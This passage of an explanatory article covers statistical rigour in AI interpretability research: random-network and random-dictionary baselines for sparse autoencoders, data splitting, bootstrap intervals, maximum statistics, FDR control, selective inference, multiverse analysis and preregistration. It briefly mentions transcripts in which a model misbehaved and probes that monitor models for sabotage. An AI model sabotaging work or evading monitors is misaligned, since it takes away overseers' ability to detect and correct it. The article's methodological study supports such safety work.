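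*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looks for concepts in the raw dimensions of three language models, without an SAE. Here too, the trained models scored higher, at 0.76 to 0.84 compared with 0.60 to 0.68 for random copies, where 0.5 is chance. Of 175 concepts, the search found 11 in the random copy of Mistral 7B and none in the other two copies. The paper attributes the copies' above-chance scores to similarities between token embeddings that survive the random layers. There was only one random copy of each model, so the Monte Carlo p-value for any one model can't be below 0.5. The evidence is stronger than this p-value suggests, because the gap was large and in the same direction for all three models.

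A random baseline can also show that a measure fails to distinguish trained networks from random ones. *The Standardization Trap* (2026) tests whether networks that make predictions from tables process the labels of different rows jointly. It compares each trained model with 12 random copies. On one measure, every trained result was at least 29.5%, and no random copy exceeded 3.4%. On a simpler measure, four of the trained models fell within the range of their random copies in every test, so that measure alone would have given no evidence that training mattered for those four.

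### Random dictionaries

Korznikov and colleagues left the language model intact and randomized parts of the SAE. An SAE has an encoder, which calculates how active each latent is, and a decoder, which holds the directions that the SAE adds together. They trained three restricted versions:

- In the frozen decoder, the directions are random and never change, but the encoder learns.
- In the frozen encoder, random weights determine when each latent fires, apart from a learned threshold, and the decoder learns.
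- In the soft-frozen decoder, each direction starts at random and can move only while its cosine with the starting direction stays at 0.8 or higher. The encoder learns freely.

The paper's abstract reports that these baselines match fully trained SAEs, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. The table gives separate results for one type of SAE at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, taken from the better of two random starts for each baseline.

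| Version | Explained variance | Probing, best latent | Probing, best five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Explained variance measures how well the SAE reconstructs the activations. The probing score is the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the latents that best separate two groups of texts, where guessing would give 0.5. For causal editing, the researchers transfer latent values between two cities to try to change one fact, such as Paris's country, without changing others, such as its language. The score is the average of success at changing the intended fact and success at preserving the others.

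No single baseline matches the trained SAE in every column. The 0.69 for probing comes from the frozen decoder, which scores 0.55 for editing, and the 0.73 for editing comes from the soft-frozen decoder, which scores 0.66 for probing. The headline figures therefore compare the trained SAE with the best baseline on each measure, which favours the baselines.

An edit that changes nothing would get an editing score of about 0.5, because it would fail completely at the intended change but leave everything else alone. The frozen decoder's 0.55 is therefore barely better than no edit. At layer 19, every version of this SAE, including the fully trained one, scored between 0.49 and 0.51. These scores probably match because hardly any edits worked.

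Korznikov and colleagues ran 30 significance tests for each measure, across several layers, models and types of SAE. The fully trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 tests of explained variance, 21 of probing and 20 of editing. They had only three training runs of each version, so some of the tests that found no significant difference may have missed a real one.

The single-latent probing result still supports the argument. Even the frozen encoder reaches 0.64, and in another type of SAE the frozen decoder scores 0.702, compared with 0.704 for the trained version. With 73,728 latents to choose from, some will separate two groups of texts whatever the SAE has learned. A high score for the best latent is therefore weak evidence that training found a meaningful direction. The gap between the trained and frozen versions is larger for the best five latents, at 0.05 to 0.13.

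### How much the soft-frozen baseline can learn

The soft-frozen decoder comes closest to the trained SAE overall, but it is also the least random. If r is a latent's random starting direction, a direction d at the cosine limit can be written as

d = 0.8r + 0.6u

Here u is at right angles to r, and all three have length 1, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. The SAE can learn any u, so the learned component can have length 0.6. Two random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B's residual stream typically have a cosine of about 0.02. A soft-frozen latent can reach a cosine of about 0.6 with almost any useful direction.

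Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the probability of a given feature lying within the allowed range of any latent is below 10⁻³¹⁵. A soft-frozen latent will therefore almost never point exactly along the feature, but it can still move a long way towards it.

They tested tighter limits too. The table also includes the frozen decoder with the same kind of random start, which is equivalent to a limit of 1.

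| Minimum cosine with the start | Longest learned component | Explained variance | Probing, best latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit (fully trained) | 1 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| 1 (frozen decoder) | 0 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

Removing the last 0.31 of learned direction cuts explained variance from 0.69 to 0.43 and eliminates most of the remaining ability to edit. These two measures therefore depend on learned directions, although a small learned component is enough for a good score. Scores from probing with the best latent hardly depend on learned directions.

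Both decoder baselines still train the encoder, so they don't randomize when the latents fire. Probing accuracy and interpretability scores depend on when latents fire, which makes the frozen encoder the more relevant baseline for them. Only about 30% of the frozen encoder's latents had an interpretability score above 0.7, while the fully trained SAE averaged 0.90. The headline therefore shouldn't be read to mean that random features are as interpretable as learned ones.

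### A test with known features

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and made each activation by summing about 20 of them. They trained four types of SAE with 3,200 latents each and checked how many of the original directions the SAEs had found.

When all the features were equally common, three of the four types of SAE explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the features. BatchTopK, for example, found three of 3,200. The fourth type, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of latents for every activation, found 99.9%. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, the SAEs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK found 43% of the features, and the other three types found 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

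Good reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that an SAE has found the right features. The percentages may not carry over to language models, although Korznikov and colleagues argue that more realistic data would only make the task harder. About 20 of their artificial features are active at once in 100 dimensions, compared with 160 active latents in 2,304 dimensions for their Gemma SAEs, so the artificial features interfere with each other more. TopK's advantage also disappeared on real activations, where its frozen versions again came close to the fully trained one.

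### Later comparisons

Follow-up work in 2026 looked for measures that separate trained SAEs from random ones more reliably. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) scored the same SAE five times with different random seeds and used the spread to calculate how far apart two single scores must be before the difference is unlikely to be evaluation noise.

| Measure | Smallest reliable difference |
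|---|---|
| Auto-interpretability | 0.016 |
| Probing, best latent | 0.035 |
| Probing, best latent, with 113 data sets instead of 5 | 0.004 |
| Causal editing, combined score | 0.004 |

By this standard, a single comparison could not distinguish probing scores of 0.69 and 0.72, but it could distinguish the soft-frozen decoder's 0.66 from 0.72. These thresholds account only for the noise from scoring one SAE repeatedly. Retraining adds more noise, and the fully trained SAE's editing score had a standard deviation of 0.049 across Korznikov and colleagues' three runs.

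Chanin also found two benchmark measures that fell as SAEs trained. Both score an SAE by deleting the latents linked to a concept and checking the effect on probes. With 500 latents deleted, an untrained SAE scored better than a trained one. A random baseline could therefore match or beat a trained SAE simply because the measure is faulty.

Noël (2026), in *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, switched off single latents and measured the change in the language model's predictions. Latents from a trained SAE typically had 2.10 times the effect of latents from an untrained random dictionary (95% interval 1.84 to 2.42), but only 1.19 times the effect of latents from a soft-frozen SAE (1.02 to 1.39). The trained SAE's latents had larger effects than both baselines, but the size of the difference depended heavily on how much the baseline could learn. Noël trained these SAEs on only 12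 million tokens, but the ratio to the untrained dictionary was similar, at 2.27, for one of Google's SAEs, which had far more training.

The same comparison can also change direction depending on how the effect is measured. Noël compared the 10% of a dictionary's latents that fired least often with a similar group from a random dictionary. The first group's raw effect was 0.68 times that of the random group, but the ratio was 1.69 when each effect was divided by the size of the change to the activations. Both results were statistically significant.

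Random dictionaries can also compensate for poor directions by using more of them, so a fair comparison has to account for the number of active latents. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026), SAEs with random decoders had more active latents than trained SAEs in every setting but still reconstructed the activations less well.

Reproducibility separated the trained network from the random one more clearly than interpretability scores did. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 from different random starts. They counted a latent as reappearing in another SAE if that SAE had a latent whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7. About 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. When they repeated the procedure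 on a GPT-2 with random weights, the stable share fell sharply, although the latents could still get high auto-interpretability scores.

Korznikov and colleagues based the soft-frozen baseline on the idea that SAEs may succeed through small adjustments to their random starting directions. They suggested this after noticing that an SAE's directions were still close to their starts after 10% of training, when reconstruction was already good. If two latents started in unrelated directions and each moved as far as the soft-frozen limit allows towards the same feature, their cosine would be only about 0.36 (0.6 × 0.6) in GPT-2. But more than half of the latents in Gerasimov and colleagues' SAEs matched at 0.7 or higher in nearly every run, so many must have moved further than that limit.

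An unstable latent may still be meaningful. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable latents from different runs spanned much the same subspace, just as different pairs of axes can span the same plane. They reproduced this with artificial data in which 20 real features shared a plane. The SAEs found the plane reliably, but the directions of individual latents varied from run to run.

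## Statistical safeguards and how to report a visualization

A random-network baseline can show that a pattern comes from training, but researchers need other safeguards to check whether the pattern will reappear on new texts, whether a circuit is the only one that works, and whether the measurement fits the claim.

### Matching the safeguard to the error

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* divides the field's failures into four types. The table pairs each with the safeguards that help.

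| Failure | Example | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | A latent ranks first on one set of prompts and 900th on the next | Data splitting, bootstrap intervals, maximum statistics, FDR control, selective inference, preregistration |
| Misspecification | A straight-line probe for something the network stores on a circle | Reporting how much the explanation misses, and trying another kind |
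| Non-identifiability | Two different circuits both reproduce the behaviour perfectly | More interventions, multiverse analysis, showing every explanation that fits |
| The measure does not match the claim | Probe accuracy as evidence that the network uses a property | A baseline or experiment that tests the claim itself |

Most statistical safeguards address only estimation error, which more data also reduces, but more data does not correct misspecification. For example, if a network stores the months as twelve evenly spaced points on a circle, a linear probe for the month's number, from 1 to 12, can explain at most 63% of the variation, because December is next to January. A linear probe for the circle's two coordinates can explain all the variation in those coordinates.

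Collecting more data of the same kind also doesn't fix a mismatch between measure and claim. Guo and colleagues proved this for latents that researchers find with ordinary prompts and then use for steering. Ordinary prompts vary the activations only in some directions, and steering usually pushes them in others. Two networks could give the same outputs on every ordinary prompt and still respond differently to steering, so no statistic from those prompts can determine what steering will do. When the researchers picked latents for their large regression coefficients, those coefficients were typically over a hundred times the real effect of a small steering step.

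### Splitting the data

The simplest protection against circular analysis is to divide the texts into two sets before looking at any results. The researcher uses the first set to choose the latent, layer or threshold, and the second set only to measure the effect. Ordinary statistics are valid on the second set even if the researcher made the choice by browsing the first.

In *Inference conditional on selection*, Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026) simulated the effect of skipping this step. They picked the highest of several simulated candidates with no real differences and calculated an ordinary 90% confidence interval for it. The interval contained the true value in fewer than 1% of simulations. When one candidate was far better than the rest, this rose to close to 90%, because noise rarely changed which one was picked.

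A Bonferroni correction only partly solves this. In another simulation, one candidate had a true value of 4 and the others zero. Corrected 90% intervals for the top-ranked candidate contained its true value 98% of the time overall. When noise had put the wrong candidate on top, they did so only 81% of the time, below the intended 90%.

The split has to keep related texts together. If 500 prompts come from 50 templates, a random split will put nearly every template in both halves, and a latent that responds to a template's wording will pass the test. The researcher should assign each template, with all its prompts, to one half. Measuring on half the texts also makes the confidence interval about 1.4 times as wide.

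Splitting the data fails for some questions about clusters. Suppose a researcher finds two clusters of activations in one half of the texts and wants to use the other half to test whether a latent differs between them. The researcher must first sort the new texts into the clusters using their activations, including that latent, so the sorting itself creates part of the difference. In simulations by Neufeld and colleagues with no real clusters and no data splitting, 90% intervals for such differences contained the true value only 37% of the time. Testing whether the clusters differ in an outside property, such as the author's native language, avoids this problem.

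### Bootstrap intervals

A bootstrap interval shows how much a result depends on the particular texts in the sample. Given a sample of 1,000 texts, the researcher draws 1,000 from it at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all, and recalculates the result. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. This takes little compute because the researcher can reuse the saved activations.

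The interval covers only the kind of variation that the researcher resamples. If the researcher resamples texts, the interval doesn't measure how much the result would vary between training runs. Measuring that requires several networks trained in separate runs.

A bootstrap does not correct for selection either. In the earlier example of fifty latents, each with a true correlation of 0.30, the top-scoring one had a measured correlation of 0.49 on 100 texts. Its bootstrap interval would run from about 0.33 to 0.63, which excludes the true value. The researcher should calculate the interval on held-out texts instead.

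### A probe curve from start to finish

Researchers can use a maximum statistic to correct for a search. They repeat the whole search on null data and record the best result each time. Kriegeskorte and colleagues set the minimum cluster size in their simulated brain this way, and the same method works for a layer curve.

Suppose a researcher has 2,000 film-review sentences and a trained network with 12 layers, and wants to know whether training made sentiment easier to decode. The researcher sets aside 1,000 sentences and trains a probe on the rest at every layer of the trained network and of 100 random networks.

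Testing each layer separately would take at least 239 random networks, as calculated earlier. With only 100, the p-value can't be as low as the Bonferroni cut-off of 0.0042.

A maximum statistic needs no new networks:

1. For each layer, calculate the mean and standard deviation of accuracy across all 101 networks. Including the trained network here means that the test treats all the networks alike.
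2. Express each network's accuracy at each layer as a lead over that mean, in standard deviations. Otherwise, layers where every network does well would dominate the maximum.
3. Record each random network's largest lead at any layer.
4. For each layer of the trained network, count the random networks whose largest lead is at least as big, add 1, and divide by 101.

The table shows invented results for four of the 12 layers.

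| Layer | Trained network | Mean of all networks | Lead in standard deviations | p, layer tested alone | p, maximum statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.5% | 74.0% | 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 76.0% | 73.6% | 2.4 | 0.020 | 0.069 |
| 8 | 78.0% | 73.0% | 4.0 | 0.0099 | 0.0099 |
| 12 | 77.0% | 72.5% | 3.0 | 0.0099 | 0.020 |

Layer 4 looks significant by itself, but six of the 100 random networks had a lead of 2.4 or more at some layer, so it is no longer significant. Layers 8 and 12 are still significant. The p-values already account for the search across layers, so the researcher compares them with 0.05 rather than 0.0042. A significant result could have come from as few as 19 random networks, although it would have been less reliable.

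Errors are similar at neighbouring layers, and the maximum statistic accounts for this automatically. If the leads at all 12 layers of a random network rise and fall together, the largest will be about the same as the lead at any one layer, so the correction will be small.

The researcher then measures the effect at layer 8 on the 1,000 held-out sentences. The lead over the random networks falls from about 5 percentage points to 4, with a 95% bootstrap interval of 1.6 to 6.4. Such a drop is typical when a layer is chosen because it performed best.

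Neither result shows that layer 8 is special. If the researcher repeatedly resamples the first 1,000 sentences and finds the best layer each time, layer 8 might win in 58% of the samples and layers 7 and 9 in most of the others. A careful researcher would then refer to the middle layers in the caption, and would claim only that training made sentiment easier to decode there, because the analysis didn't test whether the network uses that information.

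The three probing experiments in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* each used 100 random networks and tested layer by layer, with no stated correction for the number of layers. The part-of-speech experiment found BERT's middle layers significant, but 100 random networks are too few for any of the model's 12 layers to pass a Bonferroni cut-off. Reanalysing the existing results with a maximum statistic would show whether the finding holds.

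### Thousands of correlated latents

To use a maximum statistic on an SAE, the researcher shuffles the labels on the texts, recalculates every latent's correlation with them, and keeps the strongest. After 1,000 shuffles, the cut-off is the value that only 5% of these maxima exceed. Shuffling only the labels preserves which latents fire together, so a dictionary with many near-duplicates gets a lower cut-off than under Bonferroni, which counts each duplicate as a separate test. Latents that fire on only a few texts can produce extreme correlations by chance and raise the cut-off for the rest, so it is better to convert each correlation to a p-value first and keep the smallest.

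For a list of candidates, limiting the FDR is enough. The Benjamini–Yekutieli version of the usual procedure works under any dependence between latents, but it divides the target rate by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m, where m is the number of latents tested. For 73,728 latents, that sum is about 11.8, so a researcher who wants an FDR of 5% has to run the usual procedure at 0.42%.

The knockoffs that Enkhbayar used build the dependence into the comparison instead. The method picks the smallest margin t for which

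(1 + number of latents with W ≤ −t) / (number of latents with W ≥ t) ≤ q

Because of the 1 in the numerator, a target of q = 0.1 produces either a list of at least ten latents or no list at all.

Enkhbayar's paper also shows how circular analysis can return after a valid selection. It presents a Cohen's d of 1.79 between the 129 selected latents and the rejected ones as evidence of a real separation, but d is calculated on W, the score used to select them. Normally distributed noise, cut at the same point, would give a d of about 2.7. The paper also suggests reporting that at most 10% of the 129 are false, but the FDR is an average over repeated studies, so the share in any one list can be higher.

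### A p-value for a thresholded region

Selective inference corrects mathematically for how results were selected, without new data. Suppose a figure shows only units with a z-value above 2, and one of them has a z-value of 2.3. Chance alone would produce 2.3 or more about 1% of the time, which looks significant, but the figure would have left the unit out if its value were below 2. Among noise units that pass 2, about 47% also pass 2.3, so the valid p-value is 0.47. For a unit with a z-value of 4, it is 0.0014.

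Miwa, Duy and Takeuchi (2023) applied this to heatmaps in *Valid P-Value for Deep Learning-Driven Salient Region*. They trained a network on brain scans, marked the pixels where a saliency map exceeded a threshold, and tested whether the marked region was, on average, as bright as the same region in a healthy person's scan. An ordinary test doesn't account for the network having used the same scan to choose the region.

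The method changes the scan's values along a single line, so that only the difference in brightness varies. It finds every stretch of the line where the network would mark the same region, then calculates how unusual the observed difference is within those stretches. For networks made of piecewise linear operations, as many image networks are, the software can find the stretches exactly.

On a scan with no tumour, the ordinary p-value was 0.00 and the selective p-value was 0.43. Both were 0.00 on a scan with a tumour. A Bonferroni correction also prevented false positives in simulations, but it missed far more real effects than the selective test because it corrects for every region the network could have marked, and even a 16 × 16 pixel image has about 10⁷⁷ possible regions.

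In *Statistical Test for Attention Map in Vision Transformer* (2024), Shiraishi, Miwa and colleagues extended the method to transformers, which are not piecewise linear. They searched the line in small steps, with finer steps near where the region changes, and compared brightness inside and outside the region. For a tumour-free scan, the ordinary test gave a p-value of 0.000 and the selective test gave 0.801. On 1,000 images of pure noise for each setting, the ordinary test and a permutation test both produced too many false positives, while the selective test did not. Related work covers graph networks (*Statistical Test for Saliency Maps of Graph Neural Networks via Selective Inference*, 2025) and clusters (*Selective Inference for Deep Clustering in Latent Spaces*, 2026). *si4onnx* (2025) is a Python package for such tests.

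These tests assume that the image contains bell-shaped noise whose size is known or estimated separately. They also test the image rather than the network. A small p-value means that the marked pixels really are unusually bright, which helps a doctor looking for a tumour. It doesn't show that the network's decision depended on those pixels, which is what an interpretability claim needs.

Selective inference can also leave very little information. Suppose the best latent in a dictionary has a z-value of 4.4 and the runner-up has 4.3. Given that the best had to exceed 4.3, its p-value is 0.63. If it had scored 6, the p-value would be 0.0001. When the top two are nearly tied, confidence intervals can become too wide to be useful, and Neufeld and colleagues cite a proof that the intervals' average width is infinite. The researcher must also write down the exact selection rule, which is impossible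 after browsing informally. For language models, splitting the data is usually the better choice because new text is easy to obtain.

### Running every reasonable version

A researcher who runs only one analysis can still get a false positive by choosing that analysis after seeing the data. The statisticians Gelman and Loken call this the garden of forking paths. A multiverse analysis runs all the reasonable alternatives and shows every result.

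In a well-known example from outside AI, a study found that hurricanes with female names were deadlier. Other researchers reran the analysis with thousands of plausible models, and the published estimate was an extreme outlier.

For the 12-layer probe, the researcher might try two ways of combining the tokens, three probe settings, two sets of reviews and two ways of randomizing the networks, which gives 24 curves. If training helps the middle layers in 22 of them, but the best layer ranges from 6 to 11, the finding that training helps the middle layers is robust, while the exact peak depends on the analysis choices.

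Agreement among the 24 curves is weaker evidence than agreement among 24 independent experiments, because the curves share the same network and many of the same texts. A flaw in those shared texts would affect every curve. The result also depends on which versions the analyst considers reasonable. Any finding can look fragile if the set includes a dozen poor methods, or solid if it includes a dozen near-copies.

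A researcher can publish the best of the 24 curves and still test it fairly. There are 288 combinations of version and layer, so a Bonferroni correction would require 5,759 random networks. With a maximum statistic, 100 are enough if the researcher runs all 288 combinations on each network and records the largest lead.

Multiverse analysis is also the safeguard most likely to reveal non-identifiability, because different versions may find different circuits that work equally well.

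### Preregistration

Preregistration means writing down the hypothesis, the analysis and the criteria for success before seeing the results. This prevents a researcher from choosing a threshold or measure because it gives a favorable result.

*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* studied automated labels, starting with a pilot of 40 neurons. After the pilot, but before extending the study to 400 neurons, the researchers fixed the comparison and the statistical test, worded three possible conclusions, and ruled out dropping neurons later. They list separately the analyses they thought of afterwards.

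*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), which compares how different models represent the same things, lists every preregistered prediction with its outcome, including the failures. If a clear trend misses its threshold, the paper reports both the failed test and the size of the trend. The plan to report results at the middle, last and best layers was fixed in advance, which prevents the researchers from switching between them.

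How researchers record their predictions matters. For *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026), a study of networks of language models, the researchers saved their predictions with a timestamp and a hash, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file. They note that this is a local record. Someone could still save five predictions this way and reveal only the one that came true. For the fourth study in *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026), also about language models, the researchers used a public registry. Their plan stated that they would call the results "descriptive only" after any recorded deviation. One deviation occurred, and they followed the rule.

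Preregistration is easier to get around in interpretability than in brain imaging. Scanning a hundred people is a major undertaking, but a researcher can run a probe in minutes, see the result and then register it as a prediction. A preregistered plan is more convincing when it concerns a model or data set that nobody could have tested yet.

### What papers from 2025 and 2026 do

Every major safeguard now has at least one user in interpretability or close to it, but few papers combine several.

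| Safeguard | Example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Data splitting and FDR control | Guo and colleagues | False discoveries across all eleven tasks together |
| FDR control for correlated latents | Enkhbayar | 98% of the dictionary |
| Random-network nulls | *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* | The number of layers |
| Bootstrap | Méloux and colleagues, on circuits | Whether a stable circuit is correct |
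| Multiverse analysis | Mahale, on circuits | Other models and tasks |
| Preregistration | *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* | Analyses added later, which the paper lists |

Guo and colleagues also disclose that their example about the word "Turkish" was the only case that met the rule they had set for choosing an illustration, so readers know not to treat it as typical.

The idea of reform has reached the main machine learning conferences. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* was on the 2026 programme of ICML, one of the largest.

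### What reform did for brain imaging

The clearest success in brain imaging was that correcting for multiple comparisons became normal, although many papers still used loose cluster thresholds. Open data also helped. When seventy teams analysed the same scans, they shared their unthresholded maps, which let other researchers reanalyse them.

The reforms left researchers free to choose their analysis. The seventy teams had the same hypotheses in advance and still disagreed, which suggests that a preregistration must specify the analysis as well as the question. Surveys of published methods don't directly show how many false findings the reforms prevented.

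The main drawback of the stricter rules was that studies needed more people. Suppose a response is half as large as the typical variation between people. To detect it in a given voxel with 80% probability, a study needs about 70 people at p < 0.001, and about 140 if it applies a Bonferroni correction for 100,000 voxels. A permutation test would need somewhat fewer. Correlations between the brain and behaviour are much weaker, and Marek and colleagues concluded in 2022 that reproducible studies of them require thousands of people. Few laboratories can scan that many on their own, and a small study that follows the stricter rules will miss many real effects.

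### Objections

Some researchers worry that strict rules would stifle discovery. The statistician John Tukey, whom Neufeld and colleagues quote, defended exploration by asking, "How can an undetected criminal be put on trial?" In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Morcos and Leavitt (2020) consider intuition essential for finding good questions, but they want researchers to turn it into falsifiable hypotheses. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work from its recommendations.

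Researchers can browse a million latents without statistical correction, but they shouldn't present an exploratory picture as a result. They should first test the most promising latent on texts that played no part in the search, which takes an hour or two in most language-model research. If the data are too scarce for this, as with the few real transcripts in which a model misbehaved, the honest course is to label the figure as exploratory.

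Corrections also reduce statistical power, and a safety team may care more about missing a real warning sign than about a false alarm. For common latents, the loss is easy to offset with more texts. To detect a correlation of 0.10 with 80% probability, a researcher needs about 1,700 texts at p < 0.001 and about 3,350 with a Bonferroni correction for 73,728 latents. Doubling the number of texts is much easier than doubling the number of brain scans. Rare latents are harder to test because a corpus may contain only a few texts that activate them. A team that can check every alarm by hand can reasonably accept a high FDR, as long as it states the rate.

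Large null distributions can also take a lot of compute, especially when each random network needs its own SAE. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* counters that several nulls take little compute and that 20 runs are enough to reach p < 0.05. For a figure with many tests, 20 runs are enough only with a maximum statistic.

A tiny effect can be highly significant without being useful, and a probe that catches sabotage other monitors miss can be useful even if no one can explain it. Some therefore argue that usefulness matters more than significance. This is the strongest objection, but usefulness also has to be measured and compared with an alternative. A probe that catches 80% of sabotage is not impressive if a simple keyword search catches 78%. Many people assumed that saliency maps were useful because they looked informative, but Morcos and Leavitt describe one experiment in which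 the maps did not help people predict what a network would do, and another in which they helped only slightly.

Better methods can fix some problems without formal statistics. But many of the improvements so far, such as control tasks for probes and random baselines for SAEs, are statistical safeguards that researchers reinvented separately for each method.

### What to report with a figure

A figure that supports a claim should come with six pieces of information, in the caption or an appendix:

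1. **Counts before and after each filter.** "73,728 latents, of which 61,204 fired often enough to test and 212 passed" lets a reader work out how many could have passed by chance.
2. **The thresholds and settings tried.** This includes the ones that gave a worse picture, and whether the researcher chose the final one before seeing the results.
3. **The data without a threshold.** A faded background, a second panel or a downloadable file will do. It shows whether a blank cell means no effect or one just below the cut-off.
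4. **Randomly sampled examples.** These should appear beside the top ones, along with the share of all activations that each group represents.
5. **The null.** "Random" is too vague, since shuffled labels, new weights and random layers with trained embeddings answer different questions. The number of null runs matters too.
6. **The size of the effect over that null.** It needs an interval, and the measurement should come from data that played no part in the selection.

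For the probe curve, all this fits in a short caption:

> The plot shows the accuracy of a linear sentiment probe at all 12 layers of one trained network (black) and 100 networks with random weights (grey), on 1,000 film-review sentences, with no filtering. Across all 24 versions of the analysis, which are shown in the appendix, the best layer ranged from 6 to 11. At layer 8, the trained network beat the random ones after correction for the search across layers (p = 0.0099). On 1,000 other sentences, its accuracy at that layer was 4 percentage points higher than theirs (95% interval 1.6 to 6.4). The analysis did not test whether the network uses the sentiment information that the probe detects.
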